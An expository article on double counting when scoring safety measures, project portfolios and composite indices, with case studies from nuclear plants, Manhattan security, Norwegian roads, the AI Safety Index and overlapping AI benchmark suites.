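Each product equals 1 only if the operator buys both measures, so −20ab removes the double count for A and B, and 30gh adds what the detector and valve achieve together. Linear solvers cannot handle products directly, but the operator can replace ab with a new variable y and require y ≤ a, y ≤ b and y ≥ a + b − 1. *Maximizing Submodular Set Functions* (Nemhauser and Wolsey, 1981) formulates the submodular problem as an integer programme, with pairwise products as a special case.

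For ten measures, pairwise terms require 45 interaction estimates, compared with 1,023 terms for full inclusion and exclusion. The pairwise total is exact here because no incident appears on three lists. In the earlier variation where A, B and C could each stop the same 10 incidents, the pairwise total for the three would be 40 instead of the correct 50.

The most general remedy is to score complete sets of measures, called portfolios. The analyst calculates the joint effect and cost of every candidate set and discards any set if another has a greater effect at a lower cost. This handles any kind of overlap, complementarity or shared cost, but the number of sets doubles with every added measure.

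### Nuclear safety measures

Nuclear engineers have often chosen improvements by importance measure. They improve the component with the highest score, recalculate the scores and repeat. *Portfolio optimization of safety measures for reducing risks in nuclear systems* (Mancuso, Compare and colleagues, 2017) compared this method with a search over whole portfolios. The test case was the airlock of a Canadian-designed CANDU reactor, which keeps the pressure inside the reactor vault lower than outside so that contaminants do not escape.

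The researchers took the combinations of failures from a fault tree for an airlock accident in 2011. They converted the tree into a Bayesian network, a diagram of events in which each event's probability depends on the events that lead to it. Unlike a standard fault tree, the network can represent several degrees of leakage in a pipe. An algorithm then searched for the portfolios of measures with the lowest risk at each level of cost, skipping those that could not qualify.

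Mancuso and colleagues' slides on the same case, *Bayesian approach for safety barrier portfolio optimization* (2017), list nine basic failures, including a faulty pressure valve and an empty tank. The valve has a one in 10,000 probability of failing, which two actions can reduce.

| Action on the valve | Cost | Remaining failure probability, as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration test | 30 | 1/10 |
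| Sensor | 40 | 1/100 |
| Both | 60 | 1/10,000 |

Buying the two actions together costs 10 less than buying them separately, and leaves a tenth of the failures predicted by multiplying their residuals. An importance score for the valve includes neither the saving nor the combined effect. Engineers can use the score to see that the valve matters most, but not to choose an action for it, or to judge whether several cheap actions elsewhere would reduce risk more than an expensive one on the next component.

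Mancuso and colleagues report that, at different cost levels, their portfolios left considerably less residual risk than choosing measures by importance did. The result comes from one illustrative system, and the size of the gain depends on how engineers make the choices that importance scores leave open. The team later extended the method to accidents that develop over time in *Portfolio optimization of safety measures for the prevention of time-dependent accident scenarios* (2019).

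Importance rankings performed better in Losoi's (2013) bachelor's thesis, *Optimal Risk Reduction Portfolios in Fault Tree Analysis*. Losoi wrote an integer programme that minimises the summed probability of a system's minimal cut sets within a budget. For each cut set, the programme multiplies the components' failure probabilities one after another, using the reduced value for any improved component. He applied it to a reactor's residual heat removal system. As the budget grew, the best order for improving components roughly matched their ranking by Fussell-Vesely importance.

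One likely reason for the difference is that Losoi allowed only one improvement per component, so an engineer who knew which component to improve also knew what to buy. The airlock case had competing actions on the same component and a discount for combining them, and a portfolio search helps most with choices of this kind.

*Selection of projects primary and secondary mitigation actions through optimization methods* (2023), a study of a completed nuclear decommissioning project in Italy, also included the new risks that mitigation actions can create. It found that an optimised set of actions would have reduced delays more than the project's actual choices and better balanced cost against the risks covered. Nobody carried out the optimised set, so this advantage is an estimate.

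### Security measures in Lower Manhattan

Chatterjee, Hora and Rosoff (2014), in *Portfolio Analysis of Layered Security Measures*, scored all 128 combinations of seven measures against terrorism in Lower Manhattan: random vehicle inspections, permanent street closures, temporary checkpoints, random bag searches, X-ray machines and metal detectors in lobbies, more visible police, and 1,700 extra surveillance cameras. They tested each combination against five scenarios modelled on attacks in Mumbai, Tokyo, Madrid, London and Israel.

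For a given portfolio, the expected annual risk reduction is:

R = Σ tᵢcᵢ [1 − Π (1 − dᵢⱼ)(1 − eᵢⱼ)]

The sum runs over the scenarios i and the product over the measures j in the portfolio. For each scenario, t is the frequency without the measures and c is the expected loss if the attack succeeds. A measure deters a share d of attacks and thwarts a share e of those that still take place. If a measure deters 20% of attacks and thwarts 30% of the rest, 56% still succeed (0.8 × 0.7). A second, identical measure lowers this to 31%, a reduction of 25 percentage points, compared with 44 for the first.

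This is the multiplicative rule applied separately to each scenario. It makes the risk reduction submodular, so it cannot represent complementary measures. Chatterjee and colleagues call independence a first approximation and describe how to handle measures that are dependent. If two measures do the same job, such as handheld and walk-through metal detectors, the analyst excludes portfolios that contain both. If they are only partly redundant, the analyst adds a "constructed" measure for the pair, with its own estimated effects, and allows at most one of the three in any portfolio. If the measures are of little use without each other, such as an alarm and the guards who respond to it, the analyst replaces both with the constructed measure.

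The costs included effects on the local economy, which made some portfolios pay for themselves even without an attack. If decision makers will spend a fixed number of dollars in advance to avoid each dollar of loss, only six of the 128 portfolios can be the best choice. Which of the six is best depends on that number. Decision makers willing to spend $10 to avoid $1 of loss would choose more security than those willing to spend only $1. When the researchers left out the effects on the local economy, the best portfolio for those willing to spend only $1 contained all seven measures.

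The study shows that scoring whole portfolios is practical for a short list of measures, but it does not compare the result with simple addition. Its formula also leaves out attackers who change their plans, although Chatterjee and colleagues warn that weak points attract attacks. If bag searches deter a bomber from the subway, he might choose a bus instead, and protecting the subway would achieve little unless the city also protected buses. The measures would then be complementary, like the precautions against fire and flood in the warehouse.

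### Setting the size of a road-safety programme

Many measures can be adopted at different scales, such as police enforcement or speed cameras. Elvik took 39 measures for Norwegian roads and expanded each until its marginal benefit equalled its marginal cost, assuming that none of the others existed. When he valued preventing a death at 60 million kroner, the highest of three values, the separate effects added up to 228 of the 236 annual deaths. Using his two formulas for the joint effect, he estimated that the measures would together prevent 149 or 133 deaths. The programme would be too large, because the last kilometre or patrol added under each measure is worth its cost only if the other measures are absent.

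Elvik considers scaling every measure back by 133/228 but rejects this, because the joint effect of the smaller programme would again be smaller than the sum of the measures' separate effects. He calls this an endless regress and concludes that nobody can find the exact optimum. But the regress comes from setting each level separately and correcting it afterwards. An analyst with a formula for the joint effect could avoid it by choosing all the levels at once, but nobody knows which formula is right, and that is the greater obstacle.

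He does something close to greedy selection for three measures against speeding. The table shows his first six steps, with net benefits in millions of kroner a year. Section control uses cameras to measure average speed over a stretch of road.

| Priority | Step | Net benefit alone | Net benefit after other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Police enforcement up by 50% | 444 | |
| 2 | Police enforcement up by 100% | 187 | |
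| 3 | Police enforcement up by 200% | 108 | |
| 4 | Section control on the first 15 km | 38 | 35 |
| 5 | Intelligent speed adaptation in cars driven 40,000 km a year | 21 | 19 |
| 6 | The same in cars driven 35,000 km a year | 39 | 35 |

Overlap reduces the later benefits by only about a tenth. A different weakness of the ranking is that Elvik compares steps of different sizes by their total net benefits instead of their benefits per krone. If he had divided the first 15 km of section control into three steps of 5 km, they would have averaged about 12 million, and the speed adaptation systems, at 19 million, could have ranked above some of them. Dividing benefits by cost, as in the four-measure example, avoids this.

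The value placed on preventing a death affected the estimate more than the treatment of overlap did. The optimal programme left 157 deaths a year when that value was 15 million kroner, 127 at 30 million and 103 at 60 million. Switching between the two formulas changed the estimate by 12 deaths at 30 million kroner and 16 at 60 million.

### Probabilities known only as intervals

Analysts often know a failure probability only within a range, and the best portfolio may depend on where in that range the true value lies. Toppila and Salo (2016), in *Selection of risk reduction portfolios under interval-valued probabilities*, compare portfolios across the full range of each probability. One portfolio dominates another if it makes the system at least as reliable for every combination of probabilities within their ranges, and more reliable for at least one combination. The decision maker can discard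 any portfolio dominated by another that fits the budget.

Suppose three independent causes, X, Y and Z, could each destroy a plant. The probability of X is between 2% and 4%, of Y between 3% and 6%, and of Z between 0.5% and 1%. Removing any one of them costs the same. If the budget covers two, the operator should remove X and Y, since even the lowest probability for either is above the highest for Z. If the budget covers only one, removing Z is still a mistake, but the operator cannot tell whether removing X or Y is better.

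Toppila and Salo summarise such results with a core index, the share of non-dominated portfolios that contain a given improvement. An index of 1 means that the operator should make the improvement whatever the true probabilities are, and 0 means that it should not. With a budget for one improvement, removing X and removing Y each have an index of 0.5. Better data would help most with borderline improvements like these. An operator shouldn't simply buy whatever has the highest index, because an index of 0.5 is not the probability that an improvement is worthwhile, and two borderline improvements may be substitutes for each other.

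Checking dominance is feasible because the system's reliability changes linearly with each probability when the others stay fixed. The largest and smallest differences between two portfolios therefore occur when every probability is at one end of its interval. With 31 failure events, this still leaves about two billion combinations, so the algorithm uses upper and lower bounds to rule out most of them without calculating each one.

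Toppila and Salo tested the method on a residual heat removal system with 31 failure events. With very wide intervals, the exact algorithm did not finish in reasonable time for portfolios of more than five improvements, so they switched to a simplified reliability function. The method can also leave many portfolios to choose from. Losoi, who drew probabilities at random from their intervals, found 97 potentially non-dominated sets of ten components. Such a result still narrows the choice and identifies a few clear priorities.

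Toppila and Salo also give an example against choosing by importance. Their system needs two pairs of components to work, and each pair needs only one working component. Each component works half the time, or always if improved. All four components have the same importance, but improving both in one pair makes the system 75% reliable, while improving one in each pair makes it 100% reliable. Toppila and Salo present this as a drawback of greedy selection, but it applies only if the ranking isn't updated after each choice. Once one component is improved, improving the other in that pair adds nothing, so an engineer who recalculates importance will choose from the other pair.

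### When a simple ranking is good enough

Ranking measures by stand-alone effect per unit of cost takes one estimate per measure, and anyone can check it. This is an advantage in organisations because people are unlikely to feel much commitment to the output of an algorithm they cannot follow. Ollila notes, following Phillips and Bana e Costa, that people who disagree with a group's choice may pursue actions it has not approved if they feel no commitment to the decision.

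Keisler and Linkov consider this ranking a good rule if the projects interact only by competing for money. Even then, an operator that funds projects in ranked order until one doesn't fit the budget may miss the best set. The loss is at most the value of that first unaffordable project, and it is small if every project costs little compared with the budget.

A ranking can also stay the same despite overlap if each purchase reduces the marginal effects of all the remaining measures by the same percentage. The multiplicative rule for a single risk works this way, so an analyst who uses it instead of addition gets a more plausible total but the same priority list. Recalculation changes the order only when overlap is uneven. For example, A prevents 40 incidents on its own but only 10 more once B and C are in place, while D's effect is unchanged.

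When overlap is uneven, grouping the measures may be enough. D does not overlap with A, B or C, so the operator can treat those three as one group, work out the joint effect of each combination within it, and choose at most one.

| Option within the group | Cost | Incidents stopped |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0.5 | 10 |
| B | 3 | 30 |
| B and C | 3.5 | 40 |
| A | 4 | 40 |
| A and B | 7 | 50 |

A with C, and all three together, cost more than other options without stopping more incidents. D can then be added to any option at a cost of 2, stopping 18 more incidents. This gives the right answer with a budget of 7 and also with a budget of 9, where greedy selection missed it. The saving grows with the number of measures. For example, twelve measures in four separate groups of three require 28 joint effects instead of 4,095.

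Grouping works if no measure in one group prevents the same harm as a measure in another, and none needs a measure in another group to be effective. The operator also has to know enough about the overlaps to draw the groups correctly. One new power supply serving every alarm and valve on the site would connect all the groups. A single such measure only doubles the work, because the operator can evaluate each group with and without it, but ten would multiply the work by about a thousand.

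## Adding scores across several criteria

An operator usually wants more from its safety measures than a low number of incidents. It may also want few false alarms, little disruption for staff and low running costs. The usual way to combine such criteria is to score every option on each one, multiply each score by a weight and add the results. Decision analysts call this an additive value function:

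v = w1v1(x1) + w2v2(x2) + … + wnvn(xn)

Here x1 is the option's level on the first criterion, such as 12 false alarms a year. The function v1 converts that level into a score from 0, for the worst level under consideration, to 1, for the best. The weights add up to 1, and each is the relative value of moving from the worst level to the best on its criterion. A weight therefore depends on how much the options differ on that criterion. If they all cause between 10 and 12 false alarms a year, false alarms should get little weight, even if staff strongly dislike them.

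### When the scores can be added

The main condition for adding scores is mutual preferential independence, which Keeney and Raiffa discuss in their textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). It requires that trade-offs among any group of criteria not depend on the levels of the other criteria. Smith and Dyer (2021) explain in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* that, with three or more criteria, an additive function that ranks options correctly exists if and only if this condition holds.

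Suppose an operator compares gas alarms by missed leaks, false alarms and what happens when the alarm goes off. One alarm misses 3 leaks a year and gives 10 false alarms. Another misses 2 leaks and gives 20 false alarms. If both alarms only light a lamp, the operator prefers the second, because ten more false alarms waste a few minutes. If both shut down the plant, the operator prefers the first. No additive function can represent both preferences. Within each comparison, the two alarms get the same score for what happens when they go off, so that score cancels out and the ranking must be the same in both cases. The operator could solve the problem by scoring hours of lost production instead of false alarms.

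A correct ranking is enough for choosing one option. But an operator that wants to know how much better one option is than another, for example to compare benefits with costs, also needs meaningful differences between scores. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (Dyer and Sarin, 1979) develops a theory of value functions based on such differences. It adds a condition called difference independence, under which an improvement on one criterion is worth the same whatever the levels of the others.

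Adding scores fails when the outcome depends on the product of the criteria. Suppose two designs for a plant differ in accidents per year and deaths per accident, each of which can range from 1 to 10. Reducing either one from 10 to 1 is equally valuable, so each criterion gets a weight of one half.

| Design | Accidents a year | Deaths per accident | Deaths a year | Total with linear scores | Total with logarithmic scores |
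|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Second | 5 | 5 | 25 | 0.56 | 0.30 |

Linear scores give a higher total to the design that kills 15 more people a year. Logarithmic scores rank the designs correctly, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. But on the logarithmic scale, a plant with 100 deaths a year scores 0, one with 10 scores 0.5, and one with a single death scores 1. An operator who used these scores to divide a budget would value saving 9 lives as much as saving 90.

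Reducing the number of accidents and reducing the deaths per accident overlap, as two safety measures can. With 10 accidents that kill 10 people each, halving either number saves 50 lives, but halving both saves only 75.

Smith and Dyer give a similar example from health, in which the value of a life is its quality times the square root of its length, times a factor for consumption. If quality ranges from 0.2 to 1, a person with these preferences would naturally put the halfway point for quality at 0.6, but an additive function that ranks lives correctly needs it to be 0.447. Finding that point requires asking difficult questions about how many years the person would give up for better health, and Smith and Dyer say almost nobody does this. Most analysts assume difference independence, often without mentioning it.

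Some economists reject comparing strengths of preference, because no choice would reveal that one improvement is "bigger" than another. Smith at first hoped to avoid such comparisons by asking how much people would pay for each improvement. Smith and a coauthor conclude that this method still requires an assumption, because adding up separately assessed prices is valid only if the price of one improvement doesn't depend on the other criteria or on how much money the person has.

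### Scoring a means and its end

A list of criteria can also contain the same benefit twice. In *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992), Keeney distinguishes fundamental objectives, which matter for their own sake, from means objectives, which matter only because they help achieve something else. Asking why an objective matters usually reveals which kind it is. If the only answer to "why do we want fewer accidents?" is "because people get hurt", then fewer accidents is a means objective, and the fundamental objective is fewer injuries.

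Suppose a warehouse can afford either speed limiters for its forklifts or barriers between forklifts and pedestrians. On each criterion, the best option scores 100 and an option that prevents nothing scores 0.

| | Speed limiters | Barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents prevented | 40 (score 100) | 10 (score 25) |
| Injuries prevented | 4 (score 50) | 8 (score 100) |
| Total with equal weights | 75 | 62.5 |
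| Total with injuries only | 50 | 100 |

The speed limiters score higher if both criteria count, and would do so with any weight above 40% on accidents. But if accidents matter only because they cause injuries, the barriers are the better choice because they prevent twice as many injuries. Scoring accidents counts the 4 injuries the limiters prevent a second time, and also gives the limiters credit for preventing 36 or more accidents in which nobody would have been hurt.

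If accidents also damage stock, reducing damage is a second fundamental objective, and the warehouse should score it too. It could use the number of accidents as a rough measure of damage, but the weight on that measure should cover only the damage. Similarly, a company that can't forecast injuries could score accidents instead, but it shouldn't score both.

Correlation is a poor test for this kind of duplication. In the warehouse example, the option that prevents more accidents prevents fewer injuries, so the two criteria are negatively correlated across the options even though one of them is redundant. Criteria can also be positively correlated without being redundant. Road measures that prevent many deaths usually prevent many serious injuries too, but these harms fall on different people, so both criteria deserve weight. An analyst has to ask why each criterion matters, which correlations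 don't show.

### Adding values across projects

Organisations that fund several projects often add each project's scores across the criteria, then add the projects' totals to get the value of the portfolio. Golabi, Kirkwood and Sicherman (1981), in *Selecting a Portfolio of Solar Energy Projects Using Multiattribute Preference Theory*, developed an early procedure of this kind for the United States Department of Energy.

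The second addition requires scores that measure strength of preference, because the analyst is now adding differences in value. It also requires that the value of improving one project not depend on which others are in the portfolio. This condition can easily fail for qualities such as innovation, where two projects that each score 2 out of 5 aren't necessarily as good as one that scores 4.

This condition concerns what the results are worth. Overlap in the results, as between A and B in the four-measure example, is a separate problem, and the operator has to correct the count before applying any value function.

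### The score for doing nothing

Adding project values also requires the right score for projects that the organisation doesn't fund. *On the Choice of Baselines in Multiattribute Portfolio Analysis* (Clemen and Smith, 2009) shows that a standard method often gets this wrong. The method gives 0 to the worst level on each criterion and counts only funded projects, so it scores not doing a project the same as getting the worst possible result on every criterion.

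One example is a fictional consulting firm with 2,500 days of programmers' time and eight possible software projects, which it scores on profit, risk and fit with its main business. The worst financial result on the list is a loss of $13,750, so the method assigns the same loss to not doing a project. It also puts not doing a project in the riskiest category. If not doing a project earns $0 and carries no risk, but has the worst score for fit, it should score 0.258.

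| Project | Days needed | Original score | Score above doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 0.617 | 0.360 |
| E | 350 | 0.382 | 0.124 |
| H | 400 | 0.278 | 0.020 |
| E and H together | 750 | 0.660 | 0.144 |

The firm funds B, C and D under both sets of scores. It adds E and H under the original scores, but A under the corrected ones. The original scoring wrongly adds 0.258 to every project, so a pair of small projects gains twice as much from the error as one large project. The error is hard to notice because it doesn't change the ranking of individual projects.

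A safety committee could easily do the same. If it scores measures from 0 for the most disruptive to 100 for the least, a measure it doesn't adopt causes no disruption and should score 100 on that criterion. Counting it as 0 favours long lists of minor measures.

Clemen and Smith found what they believe to be the same mistake in published work on hospitals, a telecommunications company and an American intelligence agency, as well as in a leading textbook. Golabi and colleagues had avoided it in 1981. The remedy is to score both doing and not doing each project on every criterion and use the difference. Analysts who rank projects by benefit per unit of cost need the same correction. The right baseline may be uncertain. *Baseline value specification and sensitivity analysis in multiattribute project portfolio selection* (Liesiö and Punkka, 2014) offers ways to set it from incomplete judgements,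 and also covers cases where even a project with the worst score on every criterion is better than no project.

### When a second success is worth less

Adding project values also can't account for caution about uncertain results. *Nonadditive Multiattribute Utility Functions for Portfolio Decision Analysis* (Liesiö and Vilkkumaa, 2021) replaces the sum with a function in which the value of a success can depend on how many other projects succeed. The method assumes that projects with the same results are interchangeable and that preferences between uncertain results for one project don't depend on the known results of the others.

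λ(k) is the value of k complete successes when all other projects have the worst result, with λ(0) = 0 and λ(1) = 1. If each success adds 1, so that λ(k) = k, the function is the ordinary sum. To find λ(2), the analyst asks what chance of two successes, with no success otherwise, would be as good as one certain success. If the answer is 80%, then 0.8 × λ(2) = 1, so λ(2) = 1.25.

With such a function, it matters whether projects fail together. Suppose two projects each have a 50% chance of complete success and otherwise produce the worst result.

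| Relation between the projects | Ordinary sum | With λ(2) = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed or both fail | 1 | 0.625 |
| Independent | 1 | 0.8125 |
| Exactly one succeeds | 1 | 1 |

Liesiö and Vilkkumaa discuss a real choice among health projects where adding up expected values may be too simple. A prevention programme costs £650,000 and has an expected value of 0.62. Three other projects together cost the same and have an expected value of 0.58. Liesiö and Vilkkumaa suggest that officials might still prefer the three projects, so that the benefits don't all depend on one success.

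Their function doesn't support this choice if the projects succeed or fail independently and further successes are worth less. With λ(2) = 1.25, the prevention programme alone still scores 0.62, but the three projects together fall to about 0.52, because part of their expected value comes from cases in which more than one succeeds. Preferring the three would require a λ(2) of about 2.5, which means valuing two successes at more than twice the value of one. The function is still useful where successes are partly redundant or projects are likely to fail together, but it doesn't generally justify spreading money over more projects. It also takes more work, since the analyst has to make one more judgement for almost every project.

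### Composite indices

A composite index scores countries, universities or companies by putting chosen indicators on a common scale, weighting them and adding them up. Readers usually assume the weights show how much each indicator matters, but that assumption can be wrong when indicators overlap.

The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2008) describes how correlated indicators can lead to double counting. If two indicators are collinear, meaning that they move almost exactly together, the single quality they measure receives the sum of their weights. Index makers often drop one of them or give both less weight. The handbook suggests setting a threshold above which correlation is a sign of double counting, but warns against reducing weights just because indicators look redundant. For example, the share of firms that use the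 internet and the share that have a website are closely correlated, but they may measure different aspects of how firms adopt technology.

Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, measured how far an indicator's stated weight differs from its actual influence on an index. They defined influence as the share of the index's variation that the indicator can account for on its own. If the relationship is linear, this is the squared correlation between the two. In the six indices they examined, including the Human Development Index and two university rankings, influence often differed greatly from the stated weights.

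For example, an index might combine three indicators with equal weights and the same spread. The first two are perfectly correlated, and the third is unrelated to them. Either of the first two can then account for 80% of the variation in the index, and the third for only 20%. Unequal spread has a similar effect. If two unrelated indicators have equal weights but one has three times the spread of the other, it accounts for 90% of the variation.

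Changing the weights can sometimes correct this. In the index of three indicators, giving a quarter of the weight to each of the perfectly correlated pair and half to the third makes all three equally influential. But no weights could make one of the pair twice as influential as the other. Paruolo and colleagues found that correlations often prevent index makers from giving indicators the influence they intend.

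However, an indicator's weight may be right even if the indicator has no influence on the ranking. For example, if every company in an index fails to protect whistleblowers, that indicator lowers all their scores by the same amount, which may be the correct amount. Unequal influence is a fault if the index's makers have promised that each indicator will affect the ranking in proportion to its weight, but not if the weights describe how much an improvement is worth.

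### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on their safety practices. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The Summer 2026 edition, published in July, has 37 indicators in six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | tests for dangerous capabilities, external testing |
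| Current Harms | 9 | four sets of benchmark results, privacy, military use |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | risk identification, risk governance |
| Existential Safety | 4 | strategy for extreme risks, internal monitoring |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | company structure, whistleblowing |
| Information Sharing | 10 | voluntary commitments, incident reporting |

For the index, staff collect evidence on each indicator, and a panel of seven independent experts reads it. Each expert gives each company a letter grade for every domain assigned to them, weighting the indicators as they see fit rather than adding up indicator scores. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averages the experts' grades within each domain. The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores.

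Each domain therefore counts for a sixth of the overall score, however many indicators it has. This limits one kind of double counting, because splitting an indicator in two cannot give its domain more weight. Splitting can still shift weight within a domain, since people tend to give an objective more weight when analysts split it into several parts. Three of the four indicators for Governance and Accountability concern whistleblowing. If the experts weighted all four equally, whistleblowing would make up 12.5% of the overall score, compared with 7.4% for the four benchmark indicators together.

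A practice that belongs to two domains can receive credit in both, and the definitions leave room for this in several places.

| Practice | First credit | Possible second credit |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Safety Frameworks, all four indicators | Information Sharing, for keeping the 2024 Seoul pledge to develop one |
| Promising to disclose incidents | Safety Frameworks, under risk governance | Information Sharing, under incident reporting |
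| Monitoring AI systems used inside the company | Existential Safety, under internal monitoring | Safety Frameworks, under risk treatment |
| Answering the institute's survey | Information Sharing, under survey engagement | any indicator for which the answers supply evidence |

Some of these cases are weaker than they look. Safety Frameworks covers what a company has published about its plans, while Existential Safety covers the controls it actually uses, and a company could do well on one and badly on the other. The framework and the incident promise are the clearest duplications, because a single document can earn credit under two headings. The index also describes Governance and Accountability as measuring how openly companies share information and whether their public messages support responsible governance. That description fits Information Sharing better than it fits the four indicators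 on company structure and whistleblowing. It may be a drafting error, but an expert who followed it would reward openness twice.

Double credit is hard to prove from the results, as the survey shows. The five companies that answered it (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai) also have the five highest overall scores. Answering may have raised their grades in several domains, or companies with better practices may be more willing to answer. Even a small effect could change the order near the bottom, where Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud, which didn't answer, scored 0.87. If one of five experts grading a domain raised a company's grade by a single step, such as from D to D+, the company's overall score would rise by about 0.01.

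Equally weighted domains can also affect the ranking unequally. Published grades in Existential Safety run only from F to D+, so the domain separates the best and worst companies by roughly 0.2 points of overall score. Grades in Governance and Accountability run from F to B, a difference of about 0.5 points. The institute singles out existential risk as a pressing need that leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address, yet this domain does comparatively little to set companies apart. It does lower all nine scores, which seems right if all nine companies are badly prepared.

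A plain average also gives progress in one domain the same value whatever happens in the others, though the institute's own criticism of xAI suggests that the value varies. The institute says that no procedure connects the company's risk thresholds to its decisions about releasing models, so the thresholds have little force. Better tests for dangerous capabilities would be worth more to a company that had to act on the results. Experts can take this into account when they grade a domain, but averaging the grades makes no such adjustment.

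The Future of Life Institute says it sets no fixed weights so that experts can emphasise what they consider most critical, and uses absolute standards so that expectations don't vary with a company's size or location. It keeps the indicators largely stable between editions to make changes over time visible. In a two-page summary, it adds that it wants to make safety practices comparable to create reputational pressure on companies that might otherwise put profit first.

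It also acknowledges that letting experts choose their own weights can make grades less consistent. Expert judgement could handle overlap better than fixed weights, because an expert who notices that two indicators give credit for the same document can discount one of them. But an expert who grades only some domains can't know what colleagues have already given credit for in other domains. The institute keeps individual grades confidential and doesn't ask for numerical weights, so outsiders can't check whether anyone corrected for overlap. It could ask each expert to name the two or three indicators that most affected each grade, which would reveal repeated credit while still letting experts choose their weights.

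## Evaluation suites whose tests overlap

Developers judge AI systems with evaluation suites, which are sets of tests run together. Most of these tests are benchmarks, fixed collections of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Two tests can overlap because they check for the same failures, for example by prompting a model for the same kind of dangerous instructions. Their scores can also be correlated, so that systems that do well on one tend to do well on the other. The tests can also depend on the same assumption, such as that the language model grading both sets of answers correctly identifies harmful ones.

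Most research on overlap measures correlation, because calculating it requires only a table of scores. But two tests can rank every past model in the same order and still cover different failures, as in the following invented example.

| Model | Refuses dangerous requests | Ignores instructions hidden in web pages |
|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 20 |
| Second | 55 | 35 |
| Third | 70 | 50 |
| Fourth | 85 | 65 |
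| New | 95 | 30 |

Among the four older models, the second score is always 20 points below the first, so the correlation is perfect. Perhaps their developers improved training in general, which helped with both problems, while the developer of the new model worked only on refusals. An evaluator who had dropped the second test would predict that the new model scores 75 on it and would never find out that the true score is 30.

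The opposite error is also possible. If two tests measure exactly the same quality, but half of the variation in each score is due to chance, the scores correlate at only 0.5.

### Choosing tests that predict the rest

Running every benchmark on every new model is expensive. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) looks for the few benchmarks that best predict a model's scores on the others. It starts with a matrix of scores, with a row for each past model and a column for each benchmark. One such matrix contains the scores of 5,452 language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a knowledge test. Two weighted combinations of the subjects account for 90% of the variation in the models' scores.

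To make scores comparable, Smola subtracts each benchmark's average and divides by its standard deviation, then estimates the correlation between every pair of benchmarks. If an evaluator runs only one benchmark, Smola predicts the new model's score on another by multiplying its standardised score by the correlation between the two. For example, a model that scores 2 standard deviations above average on one benchmark is predicted to score 1.8 standard deviations above average on another if their correlation is 0.9. If the evaluator runs several benchmarks, the prediction comes from a linear regression on all of them. Smola measures accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average of past models.

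To choose the benchmarks, Smola recommends an objective called facility location, which Yao and colleagues had already used for this purpose:

F(A) = Σⱼ max(rᵢⱼ⁺ for i in A)

A is the set of benchmarks to run, and rᵢⱼ⁺ is the correlation between benchmarks i and j, with negative values set to zero. Each benchmark in the suite adds to the score its highest correlation with any benchmark in A, so a benchmark in A adds 1. The name "facility location" comes from the problem of placing a few facilities so that every customer is close to one.

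Suppose a suite tests college chemistry, school chemistry and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model break its rules. The two chemistry tests correlate at 0.9. Jailbreak resistance correlates at 0.3 with college chemistry and at 0.2 with school chemistry. Alone, college chemistry scores 1 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.2, school chemistry 2.1 and the jailbreak test 1.5.

An evaluator who can run only two tests and chooses them by these scores will pick both chemistry tests. Their scores add up to 4.3, which is more than the full suite's score of 3. Once college chemistry is chosen, adding school chemistry raises the score by 0.1, while adding the jailbreak test raises it by 0.7.

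| Tests run | Facility location score | Test left to predict | Share of its variance predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| College chemistry, jailbreaks | 2.9 | School chemistry | 82% |
| School chemistry, jailbreaks | 2.9 | College chemistry | 83% |
| Both chemistry tests | 2.3 | Jailbreaks | 12% |

A new test adds to the score only where it is a better proxy than the tests already chosen. The objective is therefore submodular, so the 63% guarantee for greedy selection applies. As before, the guarantee covers only the modelled score, which here is calculated from estimated correlations.

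### Why coverage beat information

Smola compared facility location with three other objectives: explained variance, entropy and mutual information. Explained variance adds up how much of each benchmark's variation a regression on the chosen set would explain, so it also counts what benchmarks predict in combination. Like facility location, it measures coverage, meaning how well the chosen tests predict the whole suite. Entropy and mutual information, which come from research on sensor placement, measure how much information the chosen scores contain.

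A small example in the paper shows how the information measures go wrong by not accounting for how well a test predicts the others. A suite has three nearly identical chemistry tests, two tests weakly related to them, a slightly noisy average of those two, and an outlier that correlates with nothing. Both coverage objectives select a chemistry test and then the average, which together represent six of the seven tests. Entropy selects a chemistry test and then the outlier, because it favours whichever test the chosen ones predict worst. Mutual information selects the average first, because the other tests predict it well, and its third choice is a second chemistry test.

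The same thing happened with real scores. In a matrix that pools nine leaderboards, selecting by mutual information usually picked the overall score on Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat benchmark, first. The other benchmarks together seemed to predict 95% of the variation in that score, but the score alone predicted them with an R² of only 0.17. Selecting by explained variance usually picked MMLU's astronomy questions first, and these predicted the other benchmarks with an R² of 0.53.

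For each of eleven matrices, Smola chose benchmarks using nine-tenths of the models, predicted the scores of the remaining tenth, and repeated this for 50 splits. The table gives the average R² for four of the matrices with five chosen benchmarks.

| Score matrix | Facility location | Explained variance | Mutual information | Entropy | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.906 | 0.913 | 0.890 |
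| Text-embedding tasks | 0.767 | 0.790 | 0.767 | 0.746 | 0.744 |
| Nine pooled leaderboards | 0.614 | 0.593 | 0.465 | 0.503 | 0.563 |
| Papers and model cards | 0.053 | −0.085 | −0.059 | −0.300 | 0.120 |

Choosing three, five or ten benchmarks gave 32 comparisons across all the matrices. Facility location was significantly better than each information measure in 15 of them and better than random choice in 16, and it was never significantly worse than any of these. It did worse than explained variance in six, by at most 0.005. The comparisons are not independent, because three of the matrices contain the same MMLU subjects, and Smola did not correct for multiple comparisons. An earlier version of the paper recommended mutual information because it beat entropy, but that difference came from rounding errors breaking a tie.

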